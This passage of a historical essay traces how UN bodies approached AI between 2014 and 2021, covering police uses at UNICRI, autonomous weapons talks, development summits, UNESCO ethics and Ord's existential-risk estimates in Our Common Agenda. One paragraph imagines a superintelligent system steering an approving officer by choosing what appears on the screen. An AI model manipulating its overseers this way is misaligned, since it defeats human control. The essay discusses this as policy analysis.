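One early project still reflected the broad remit. In 2018, Beridze proposed in *Building Trust in AI* to study how automation might affect social stability in developing countries and economies in transition. Foreign ministries would name contact points, and UNICRI would make a general assessment, followed by a detailed one in a pilot country. Officials there would then help draw up a plan of action. Beridze linked the subject to UNICRI's work by arguing that unemployment could lead to instability, and instability to migration and crime. UNICRI's later summaries of the centre's work do not mention the project.

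Policing became the centre's main subject in the same year. UNICRI and INTERPOL held their first global meeting on AI and robotics for law enforcement in Singapore on 11 and 12 July 2018. They released a report on the meeting on 21 March 2019 (UNICRI, *New Report*, 2019). In the foreword, UNICRI and INTERPOL (2019) hoped the report would make police agencies worldwide more aware of the subject.

The report covers how AI and robots can help both police and criminals. According to UNICRI's summary, it describes new digital, physical and political attacks that police must prepare for. The difficulties for the police themselves include keeping up with the technology, a shortage of technical experts, and the need for fair, accountable and explainable systems that respect human rights. The report ends with recommendations, some specifically for police chiefs.

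According to the consultancy Emerj, UNICRI wanted the report to be a primer for police leaders interested in near-term applications. Emerj's founder, Daniel Faggella, spoke in Singapore, and its staff helped with the section on uses. Emerj sells advice on such applications, so it had a reason to stress them, but its description fits the report's contents.

The second meeting, held in Singapore from 2 to 4 July 2019, put more emphasis on the responsible use of AI. It led to a report, *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, which UNICRI and INTERPOL released on 18 May 2020. According to its acknowledgements, Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI prepared the report under the guidance of Beridze and an INTERPOL official. It covers in more depth how police can use AI in four technical areas, including audio processing and the efficient use of resources, according to UNICRI's *Law Enforcement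 and Responsible AI Innovation* (2020).

### Criminal misuse, terrorism and child protection

Around the time of the second meeting, Beridze discussed AI's appeal to criminals in an interview for Tech Wire Asia's *Capturing the UN’s thoughts on the future of AI and robotics*. He said that a human hacker needs time to prepare, has to adapt to each defence and must eat and sleep, while an AI system built for the same attack could continue without a break and might adapt better than a person. He expected AI to change cybercrime mainly through its speed and adaptability. His concern was about very capable software, but in his example the attacker still decides what the software is for.

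In 2020 UNICRI's AI centre published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the security company Trend Micro. In 2021 it published two reports with the UN's counter-terrorism office, one on how terrorists might use AI and the other on how authorities could use it against terrorism online.

In the same 2019 interview, Beridze said he hoped AI would also help investigators identify images of child abuse, find signs of human trafficking in financial data and flag payments that might involve corruption. The centre later ran AI for Safer Children, an initiative with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates that helps police use AI against the sexual exploitation and abuse of children.

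By its fifth anniversary in December 2022, the centre was also preparing a toolkit on responsible AI for police forces, with INTERPOL and with funding from the European Commission, and running a public opinion survey on the police use of AI. UNICRI (2022) named the toolkit and AI for Safer Children as the projects with which the centre would continue its work. Antonia De Meo, then UNICRI's director, praised the centre for keeping "a human in-the-loop" when police use facial recognition. This form of human control means that an officer checks a match before anyone acts on it, which is far easier than controlling a superintelligent system.

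### No project on advanced AI

UNICRI's 2019 and 2022 summaries of the centre's work include no project on advanced AI or on losing control of AI systems. For the Peace Palace ceremony, UNICRI (2019) listed the central themes as opportunities for law enforcement, respect for human rights, responsible innovation, and malicious use by criminals and terrorists. The 2022 account covers much the same subjects.

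UNICRI's interest in long-term AI risk appears to have consisted of talks and briefings, mostly in 2015 and 2016, before the centre existed. The five-year review is a summary, and a longer publication may well discuss superintelligence, but UNICRI would have had good reason to mention any project or report the centre had devoted to it.

### Why the work narrowed

The mandate explains much of the centre's choice of projects, because every project needed a link to crime. Beridze found one for unemployment, but he would have struggled to find one for research on the control problem. The mandate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it was the same in 2015, when UNICRI invited Bostrom and reported a discussion of existential risk at the OPCW. It allowed UNICRI to hold a briefing on almost anything, and probably mattered more once the centre had to choose a few projects for a very small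 staff.

Funding probably pushed the centre in the same direction. The two projects that UNICRI highlighted in 2022 had support from the European Commission and an interior ministry, and both were for the police. A centre that has to find a funder for each large project will tend to do what funders want. But there is no evidence that any donor asked it to drop long-term AI risk, or that UNICRI sought money for the subject and failed to get it. The Dutch government and the city supported the centre before and after its remit narrowed.

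The idea of working on law enforcement seems to have come at least partly from the police. UNICRI and INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* credits Trygve Aandstad, a Norwegian police official who had worked at INTERPOL, with launching the initiative that led to the Singapore meetings, and Beridze and INTERPOL's Anita Hazenberg with designing and managing it. UNICRI also saw a gap, writing in its description of the centre that there was no dedicated international discussion of AI from the perspective of law enforcement and national security. Other parts of the UN were already dealing with weapons and ethics, which made policing an obvious speciality.

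Beridze's statements are consistent with this, although he did not explain a change of direction in any of them. In 2017 he spoke about society as a whole. By December 2020, in UNICRI's *Interviews* (2020), he said that the centre existed to use AI to help bring about "a world free of preventable crimes and violence". He did not reject the idea of existential risk in either period, but talked about other things.

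The change was also smaller than a comparison of 2015 with 2022 suggests. UNICRI was worried about terrorists and drones from the start, and its own accounts never said much about superintelligence. A briefing takes few resources and can include a speculative topic, but a report for police chiefs needs a practical subject and readers who will use it. As the centre moved from briefings to reports and training, a topic with no obvious user in the criminal justice system was likely to disappear. The centre still works on crime and justice, and its priorities include deepfakes, facial recognition and terrorist misuse of AI, according to UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026).

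## 2014 to 2021: AI in the UN's work on weapons, digital cooperation and ethics

UNICRI's centre was a small office with a narrow mandate, and most of the UN's work on AI in these years happened elsewhere. Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from 2014. The UN's telecommunications agency ran a summit on AI from 2017, and Guterres issued a technology strategy in 2018 and a digital road map in 2020. In 2021 UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. Of these, the weapons talks seem the most likely to have addressed long-term AI risk, because delegates argued for years about human control of machines.

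### Autonomous weapons and "human control"

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus. They had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system by 2021, but the term roughly means a weapon that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

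Campaigners did much to bring autonomous weapons to governments' attention. A small group of non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, according to the campaign's *October at the United Nations in New York*. A year later Article 36, a British organisation, published a memo proposing that governments focus on "meaningful human control". The campaign adopted the phrase and called for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select targets and use force without such control.

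About 20 representatives of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots came to New York for the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2015, less than two weeks after Bostrom and Tegmark had spoken in the city. The campaign planned a statement to the committee, a side event with Costa Rica and meetings with UN officials. By then it had more than 55 member organisations. Eight governments, counting the State of Palestine and the Holy See, had called for a ban, as had about 2,800 AI and robotics experts.

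The CCW states held informal meetings at first. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was open to all of them despite its name. According to *Convergence* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". It first met in November 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador. IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, noted that 115 leaders of AI companies had welcomed the new group in an open letter. The signatories, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, warned that autonomous weapons would allow wars "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

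In 2018 the experts produced ten "possible guiding principles". They affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In 2019 they added an eleventh principle, that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, 2019). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), which promotes the law of armed conflict, welcomed the addition.

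The CCW states adopted the list at their annual meeting, held from 13 to 15 November 2019 according to the CCW's *Final report* (2019). The principles are not a treaty and are not binding. Article 36 (2019) objected that only one paragraph was new since 2018 and criticised France and Germany for presenting the list elsewhere as a political declaration.

Throughout these discussions, human control meant control over the use of force. Delegates wanted to know whether a person decides to attack and can therefore be held legally responsible. In a message to the March 2019 meeting, which the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2019) counted as the seventh since 2014, Guterres said international law should prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement. That October, his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told governments that more work remained to keep humans "at all times in control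 over the use of force" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

Bostrom's control problem is different from the question of human control in the talks. Suppose an army requires an officer to approve every target that a system proposes. If the officer has enough time and information to refuse, the army has probably met the campaigners' demand. But if the system were superintelligent and had slightly wrong goals, the officer's approval would offer little protection. The system could influence the officer by selecting what appears on the screen, or pursue its goals without using weapons. Conversely, if a gun fires automatically at anything warm, nobody controls its use of force in the sense of the talks. Yet it poses no control problem in Bostrom's sense, because a soldier can cut the power and the gun can't prevent it.

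The remedies also differ, since a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to a civilian laboratory building a general system. But both subjects involve competition. Armies that need to react faster than their rivals have a reason to take people out of decisions, and similar pressure could lead states or companies to release advanced AI before they know how to control it. A weapons treaty would also have shown that governments can accept limits on a use of AI before it becomes common.

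They did not get that far. The group held three sessions in 2021, and delegations proposed everything from a binding treaty to no new measures at all. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group could not reach consensus on how to record its discussions, including any conclusions and recommendations. Even so, the weapons talks came closer than most of the UN's other work on AI to giving a body a real duty, because the CCW states had instructed the experts to meet and report back. The group's official title refers to "emerging technologies" in the area of autonomous weapons rather than to AI, because a weapon can be autonomous with very simple software, as the automatic gun shows.

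### AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017, working with the non-profit Xprize and more than 20 UN agencies. The summit promoted AI as a way to deal with poverty, hunger, disease, poor education and environmental damage, and according to IISD it also covered ethical, technical and social questions.

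ITU (2018) described the series as the UN's leading platform for dialogue on AI and credited the 2017 meeting with starting the first inclusive global dialogue on "beneficial AI". ITU wanted participants to reach a common understanding of what emerging AI technologies could do. The Future of Life Institute also often used the term "beneficial AI", which for the institute included keeping very capable systems under control. ITU's stated aims were about development, and the summit's name suggests the same emphasis.

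In September 2017, Pedro Conceição of the UN Development Programme described a typical example of such a use, in which an AI tool compares a government's budget and plans with the Sustainable Development Goals. Member states adopted these goals in 2015 to end poverty and protect the environment by 2030. The tool made the comparison in hours rather than the weeks it had once taken.

AI for Good was much larger than the side event at which Bostrom spoke, and it was held every year, so it could build contacts between officials and engineers. But like a side event, it could not bind governments or give a UN office a new task.

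### The 2018 strategy on new technologies

In January 2018, Guterres named new technologies as a priority for the UN, according to The Global Observatory, a website on international affairs. That September, he set out his plans in the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, an internal strategy for how UN staff should use and respond to AI, biotechnology, robotics and new materials. He did not ask governments to approve it.

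The strategy mentions AI several times. Guterres wrote that automation, AI and robotics could increase inequality and contribute to unemployment, and that neural networks "may also learn and amplify our biases". He also mentioned cyber-attacks, surveillance and terrorist recruitment on social networks. He chose the future of employment and of food security for closer study in 2018. These problems were all either visible at the time or close extensions of ones that were.

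The strategy does not discuss advanced AI or the loss of human control over AI systems. Its closest passage on long-term effects is Guterres's observation that scientists and innovators in private settings increasingly shape people's daily lives through software, as elected officials once did through laws, and that their choices "will resonate for generations to come". Bostrom was worried about a further possibility, that the scientists themselves would no longer be able to choose.

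One commitment in the strategy was broad enough to cover long-term AI risk. Guterres promised to consult on how the UN could serve as a platform for technology issues that might threaten international peace and security but that no existing instrument or process covered. These could include the control problem, but not autonomous weapons, which already had a process. But nothing in the strategy suggests that he was thinking of the control problem, and an official could also have used the commitment to start work on synthetic biology.

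The strategy committed Guterres's own staff to measures such as training, quarterly meetings on innovation and a small laboratory in his office to spread new ideas. He also wrote that engagement with new technologies was needed to carry out existing mandates and was "not a new mandate". He probably meant this to reassure governments that the Secretariat was not expanding its powers. This wording also made staff less likely to take up a problem that fell under nobody's mandate.

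### The digital cooperation panel and the 2020 road map

In July 2018 Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise him on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Its chairs were the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The 20 members served in a personal capacity, and the United Nations called their mix of backgrounds, regions and ages unprecedented.

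The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, covered the whole digital economy, with AI as one topic among many. The panel wanted engineers to design autonomous systems so that people can explain their decisions and be held accountable for the systems' use. It also opposed leaving life and death decisions to machines. Like the weapons principles, these requests emphasize accountability. They would be useful for advanced AI too, since a system that people can explain is easier to correct. But the panel's remedies were audits, certification and ethical standards, which suit products that a regulator can inspect and withdraw.

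Guterres used the report as the basis for his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which he presented in June 2020, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. He proposed in the roadmap an advisory body on AI that would include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. He wanted guidance on trustworthy, safe and sustainable AI that respected human rights. The word "safe" could cover risks from anything between a faulty medical device and a superintelligent system.

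The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) records that he did not form the body until October 2023. He had convened the 2018 panel himself, so he presumably did not need an Assembly vote for this body either. Opposition from governments is therefore not an obvious reason for the delay.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

According to *Global AI governance at the UN*, published by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI), the UN invited FLI to "co-champion" the AI work connected with the road map, alongside the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data innovation programme Global Pulse, and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, an adviser to Guterres. FLI, which existed largely because of extreme risks from technology, was therefore helping to shape a UN proposal on AI five years after Tegmark, its co-founder, first visited Headquarters.

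The group recommended the advisory body. According to FLI's summary, the body was to help countries develop and use AI, include those left out of global discussions, and apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. FLI does not list long-term AI risk among these purposes, and it would have had good reason to mention a request about extreme risks if the group had made one.

FLI was still interested in the subject. In 2017 it had published the Asilomar principles, which many AI researchers signed. Several of the principles deal with superintelligence, catastrophic risks and self-improving systems, and the last principle is a version of the Common Good Principle that Bostrom had recommended in New York. FLI may have left such ideas out because it needed the agreement of two governments and several UN offices. It may also have wanted to get a body created first, which could study more distant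 risks later. Its published summary does not make the reason clear.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also worked on autonomous weapons under the CCW, according to its *United Nations*, and it had published the open letter of July 2015 in which AI researchers called for a ban. In March 2023 it sent the UN its views on the Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement on digital technology. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) mentions the Asilomar principles and FLI's role as the road map's "civil society champion for AI". The four issues FLI highlighted in its feedback included shared prosperity and identifying and reducing risks.

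For the same agreement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran an online consultation with 41 people from 25 organisations. The participants prioritised principles including transparency, fairness and reducing risks throughout the life of an AI system. FLI was much blunter outside the UN. In the same month, it published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

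### UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, two months after Guterres released *Our Common Agenda*. Governments negotiated the text, which they had not done for the 2018 strategy or the panel's report. A UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about it, which is more follow-up than the AI for Good summits could provide.

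UNESCO's recommendation is entirely about AI and covers discrimination, privacy, employment, education, the environment and many other areas in which governments were already using AI or expected to. It also says that in the long term, AI systems could challenge people's sense that human experience and agency are special. UNESCO was concerned there with dignity and how people understand themselves, which is a different concern from a system that its makers cannot stop. The recommendation does call for human oversight, and it holds that, as a rule, people should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. The same idea recurs in the weapons talks and the panel's report.

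Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) list the recommendation among international efforts on AI in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and complain that many such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Two of the three work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extreme risks, and they propose a treaty, so they have reason to stress the weakness of softer measures. But their description fits the recommendation fairly well, since a government could comply with much of what UNESCO asked by reporting on its data protection law.

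### Why long-term AI risk had so small a place

One possible explanation is that governments bargain over uses of AI they can already see. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that international organisations either added AI to the agendas of existing bodies or created new forums for it, and that in both cases states remained the "decisive decision-makers". A subject advances in such a system when a government has a reason to push it. Ministries of defence cared about rivals' weapons, and poorer countries wanted a share of the technology. At a General Assembly meeting in October 2018, states asked for cooperation to improve livelihoods and address security and development problems, according to IISD's *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance* (2018).

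The weapons talks don't fit this explanation well. Campaigners wanted a ban before the weapons came into wide use, and governments spent seven years discussing it, so they could evidently negotiate about the future. But delegates had advantages with autonomous weapons that they lacked with superintelligence. The weapons were easy to picture and resembled ones that armies already had, and delegates could take their questions from the law of armed conflict.

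Governments did not negotiate the 2018 strategy or the panel's report, so bargaining cannot have removed long-term AI risk from either. Guterres and his staff may have guessed what governments would tolerate, and his assurance about mandates suggests they were careful. However, they would have risked little by mentioning a possible danger in an internal strategy.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone at the UN was asking for attention to long-term AI risk. Events in October 2015 support this. The campaign against autonomous weapons had about 20 people there, a coalition and one clear demand, while Bostrom and Tegmark gave two talks. Bostrom mainly recommended research, so an official he persuaded would not have known what to put in a resolution.

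FLI's role in the road map shows that the advocates were not completely absent, but the joint proposal was about capacity, representation and development. The result was much the same as if they had been absent. It also fits the bargaining explanation if FLI gave up its own concerns to satisfy its partners.

The lack of advocates with a concrete request probably explains the Secretariat's documents better than it explains the weapons talks, since the documents were the easiest to influence and needed no consensus. The scope of the treaty is enough to explain the talks, because the CCW covers weapons and a dangerous AI system need not be one. A larger campaign might have put long-term AI risk on some UN agenda before 2021, but the weapons talks suggest that an agreement would still have been a long way off.

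## 2020 and 2021: how existential risk reached the Secretary-General's report

The Future of Life Institute's work on the UN's digital road map led to no public request about extreme risks. But a year later, in *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres told governments to be ready for "more extreme, or even existential, threats" than COVID-19. He could raise the subject because governments had asked him for ideas in very broad terms, and the pandemic had shown how badly prepared they were. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute whom the UN consulted, probably influenced the wording.

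### A broad request from governments

On 21 September 2020, world leaders met by video to mark the UN's 75th anniversary and adopted a declaration, resolution 75/1. It consists mainly of 12 short commitments, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Adopt Declaration Promising Safer, More Resilient World for Future Generations*. The ambassadors of Qatar and Sweden had led the negotiations. IISD reported that governments settled the text by July through the silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless someone objects before a deadline. The UN's record of the resolution shows that no state asked for a vote in September (United Nations, 2020).

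The text, which the United Nations (2020) issued as a draft five days before the meeting, does not mention AI or existential risk. The leaders promised safe and affordable digital access and warned that malicious use of technology could increase insecurity. They came closest to discussing extreme risks in their last commitment, to "be prepared". They wrote that COVID-19 had "caught us off guard" and that governments should use the experience to prepare for other kinds of crisis.

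Near the end of the declaration, the governments asked Guterres to report back within a year with recommendations "to respond to current and future challenges". This obliged him only to write a report, and left the choice of subjects almost entirely to him. The governments had not asked him to cover existential risk, but "future challenges" could include superintelligence as easily as debt or rising seas.

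### The consultations and the pandemic

In an annex to the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres described how he gathered ideas for the report. He wrote to every mission on 8 October 2020 and held informal discussions with the Assembly in December 2020 and July 2021. The United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, organised breakfast meetings with member states on the declaration's 12 themes. Guterres also invited "thought leaders", experts and former heads of government to contribute. A group of young fellows wrote their own report, and an online exercise collected more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries.

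Before this, more than 1.5 million people had answered a survey for the anniversary. Their most urgent priority was access to health care, and their main long-term one was protecting the environment, according to Marien's review of the anniversary reports, *Our Common Agenda*. Since the survey does not explain why Guterres wrote about existential risk, the idea more likely came from the invited experts and the staff who drafted the report.

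The pandemic made existential risk easier to raise. Guterres warned that COVID-19 "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if governments did not learn from their failures. In March 2020, Ord had told Axios, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), that people lose the political will to pay for defences as their memory of the last disaster fades, which makes once-in-a-century events very hard to guard against. Existential risk is an extreme case, because humanity has never had such a catastrophe to remember.

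### Ord's advice

Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to existential risk. In 2009 he set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to whatever they think does the most good. The World Health Organization, the British aid ministry and the prime minister's office had all consulted him on global health and poverty, according to Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*. He was therefore used to advising officials and had a record on development, which is central to the UN's work.

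The UN asked Ord to contribute to *Our Common Agenda* as an outside expert. He pointed out that "future generations" includes more than today's young people. He also urged international institutions to start work on risks more severe than COVID-19, including existential risks.

Guterres made both points in the report. He distinguished today's young people from future generations, and he wrote about existential threats immediately after drawing lessons from the pandemic. The match makes it likely that Ord's advice had some effect, but doesn't prove it. Other contributors were also working on future generations, and Ord was not the only researcher in contact with the UN. According to one person involved, people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute had been talking with UN staff for more than five years.

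### The estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord's book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* came out in March 2020. He credits the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, according to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, and uses it in much the same sense. In the book, he estimated the chance that each of the main causes would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

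| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
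| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned AI" means a very capable system whose goals differ from what people want, the situation Bostrom described in his account of the control problem. It makes up more than half of Ord's total. His figures cover only the worst outcomes. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) pointed out that Ord thought disasters that kill huge numbers of people without ending civilisation were much more likely. His low figure for climate change therefore doesn't rule out enormous suffering from it.

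Ord's estimates of the natural risks rest on some evidence, since astronomers can count asteroids and humanity has the long record of survival that Bostrom had pointed to in New York. New technologies have no such record, so for these Ord gave his personal judgement after reading the research and talking to specialists. He asked readers to treat each figure as a rough order of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent.

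Ord went through his estimates one by one in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He got one in ten for AI by multiplying two guesses, a chance of about one in two that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a chance of about one in five that, if they do, they lose control of their future. A reader who accepts the first guess but puts the second at one in fifty would get one in a hundred, and no experiment available in 2020 could have settled whether that reader or Ord was right. McNicoll's review for a population journal, *Toby Ord The Precipice* (2021), described AI as both the most threatening and the most speculative of Ord's risks.

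### The essay for UNDP

Ord's ideas also reached the UN through its development programme, UNDP. Its annual *Human Development Report* ranks countries by health, education and income. Pedro Conceição, who in 2017 had described the AI tool for checking government budgets, directed the 2020 edition, which was about the pressure people put on the planet. Ord wrote a seven-page essay for it, *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020).

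In a comment published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord said he hoped to start a conversation "connecting existential risk with human development". He said the UN already did a lot about individual dangers such as nuclear weapons and disease, but less about existential risk as a whole. He presumably wanted officials to think about the whole class of risks, of which AI was one. Bostrom's 2015 talk had mainly been about superintelligence. Ord's approach suited a development agency much better, since an official could agree that humanity needs protection from catastrophes without having any opinion about superintelligent machines.

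The essay includes a box headed "Existential risk as sustainability". Sustainability was already a central idea at the UN, so the comparison gave its staff a familiar way to understand existential risk. Publication gave Ord a large audience inside the UN, but UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020* (2020) carries a disclaimer that its findings are not the official position of UNDP or of the member states on its board. UNDP asked him back, and he contributed another essay, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022), to its next report.

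### What the reference list shows

The UN published a list of sources for *Our Common Agenda*, titled *Acknowledgments and selected references*. The first part lists nearly 40 written contributions to the consultations, and the second lists other works that the drafters used. Ord's *The Precipice* and the 2020 *Human Development Report* are both in the second part. Ord is not listed among the written contributors, but the UN also thanked people who had contributed through discussions and presentations, and it described the list as incomplete. It added that inclusion was not an endorsement.

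Only one work on the list has AI in its title, "The AI Economy needs our global collaboration" by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China. The title suggests that Lee was interested in the economic effects of AI and in cooperation between countries, and it does not mention systems that escape control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* are not on the list. If the drafters encountered long-term AI risk in anything on the list, it was most likely in *The Precipice*, where Ord gives AI the highest estimate of any risk. The list does not show which parts of the book they read.

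The sources on future generations are more varied. The United Nations Foundation contributed a paper on how to "Understand, Act for, and Represent Future Generations" in international organisations. Guterres organised his proposals in much the same way, from better knowledge of the future to longer-term policies to bodies that would represent people not yet born. This similarity is quite strong evidence that his staff used the paper.

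Many of the other sources are older than longtermism. They include the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development, a 1997 UNESCO declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, and a 2013 report on the same subject from the previous Secretary-General. The UN also had its own researchers working on related questions, and the list includes *Governing Uncertainty*, by Adam Day and David Passarelli of United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organisation. Guterres could have proposed many measures for future generations without help from Oxford.

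The case for Ord's influence is stronger on existential risk, where the list includes few alternatives. Guterres wrote that humanity acquired the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age, and Ord dates the period he calls the Precipice from the same moment. But people have said this about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, was about atomic energy and weapons. Guterres also called the power to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine scientific facts "an existential risk to humanity". This is far from Ord's definition, because a society can recover from believing false things. Whoever drafted that passage had picked up the term but used it to mean something very serious.

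### The dispute over longtermist influence

Ord wrote on Twitter that he had "never imagined seeing so many proposals for empowering future generations" and governing existential risk in a single UN report. Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, were also surprised by how much interest the UN showed, but warned that governments might adopt few of the report's proposals. The report attracted less attention elsewhere. Marien, who followed the news in the United States, had seen no mention of it there.

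By 2022, some commentators were writing that the UN had begun to embrace longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Guterres had used the word "long-termism" in the report, but he meant the habit of planning ahead, which he wanted governments to learn from one another. The future people he meant were mainly the 10.9 billion expected to be born this century.

Longtermists often use far larger numbers than Guterres did. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth, almost a million times as many as Guterres counted. One of Bostrom's estimates is 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds per century, assuming that humanity's descendants settle a large region of space and turn its matter into computers. A government could agree with everything Guterres wrote about future generations and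 still reject the use of such numbers in policy.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, considered its influence dangerous. In magazine essays in 2021, Torres argued that if the future might contain so many people, almost any harm to those alive today can seem justified. Torres cited Ord's contribution to the Secretary-General's report as an example of the movement's reach. Ord had partly answered this objection in *The Precipice*, which warned against fanaticism and the idea that high stakes justify any means. That defends Ord well, but Torres also worried about what less scrupulous people might do with the same reasoning.

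Cremer and Kemp worked at research institutes in the field and agreed that human extinction deserves study. They criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they find in *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. It combines the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do now.

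Few people believe all of this. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers judged actions purely by their consequences, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being. Cremer and Kemp also argue that Bostrom's definition of existential risk has values built into it. Under that definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, this would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They expect most people to reject that comparison.

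They also criticised the field's methods, including its vague definitions, arbitrary categories of risk and neglect of what other fields know about risk assessment. Ord's estimate for AI is open to a similar complaint, because it depends on his own judgement and another researcher could not reproduce it by a set procedure. Ord acknowledged this, and a rough figure can still be useful for comparing risks if those who repeat it also repeat his warnings.

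Cremer and Kemp saw the appearance of existential risk in the Secretary-General's report as evidence that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars was gaining power. They wanted a wider range of people to join the field and the public to deliberate on its policy proposals. Defenders of the field can reply that nobody needs an unusual moral theory to oppose extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time. Ord himself offered several other reasons to oppose it, including duties between generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that these are reasons to care about extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism. This distinction matters for the field but barely weakens the case made in *Our Common Agenda*, because Guterres did not rely on strong longtermism.

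Their complaint about representation is harder to dismiss. The public had asked for health care and a cleaner environment, while the clearest known request for the UN to address existential risk came from an Oxford philosopher. But Guterres could only make proposals, and governments that together represent nearly everyone in the world would decide on most of them.

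## September 2021: the bodies and reports proposed in Our Common Agenda

On 10 September 2021, Guterres presented *Our Common Agenda* to the General Assembly. According to IISD, the meeting was an informal plenary, so governments heard his proposals without voting on them. The report has 131 numbered paragraphs on subjects from vaccines to outer space. Eight of its proposals are relevant to extreme risks and future generations.

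In chapter III.B (paragraphs 52 to 59), Guterres proposed a Futures Lab, a Special Envoy for Future Generations and a Declaration on Future Generations. In chapter IV.B (paragraphs 97 to 101), he proposed a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and an Emergency Platform. In chapter IV.C, he proposed a High-level Advisory Board and a Summit of the Future, and in chapter V he asked governments to find a new use for the Trusteeship Council, a dormant UN organ.

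Guterres justified the proposals in paragraph 54 by arguing that governments and the UN needed to understand the future better, and needed forums and texts to protect people who cannot yet speak for themselves. He also wrote, in paragraph 62, that better management of shared global concerns "does not require new institutions". That may be why he asked for a report, a set of emergency procedures and a new task for an existing council, rather than, say, a world agency for catastrophic risks.

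### The Futures Lab

In paragraph 56, Guterres promised to review the UN's capacity for foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. He proposed that UN staff assess the likely future effects of major policies and programmes, bring together foresight and planning experts from across the UN system and its partners, and report regularly on "megatrends and catastrophic risks". A megatrend is a large, slow change, such as the ageing of a population. Staff would also work with governments, universities, charities, companies and civil society on preparing for catastrophes.

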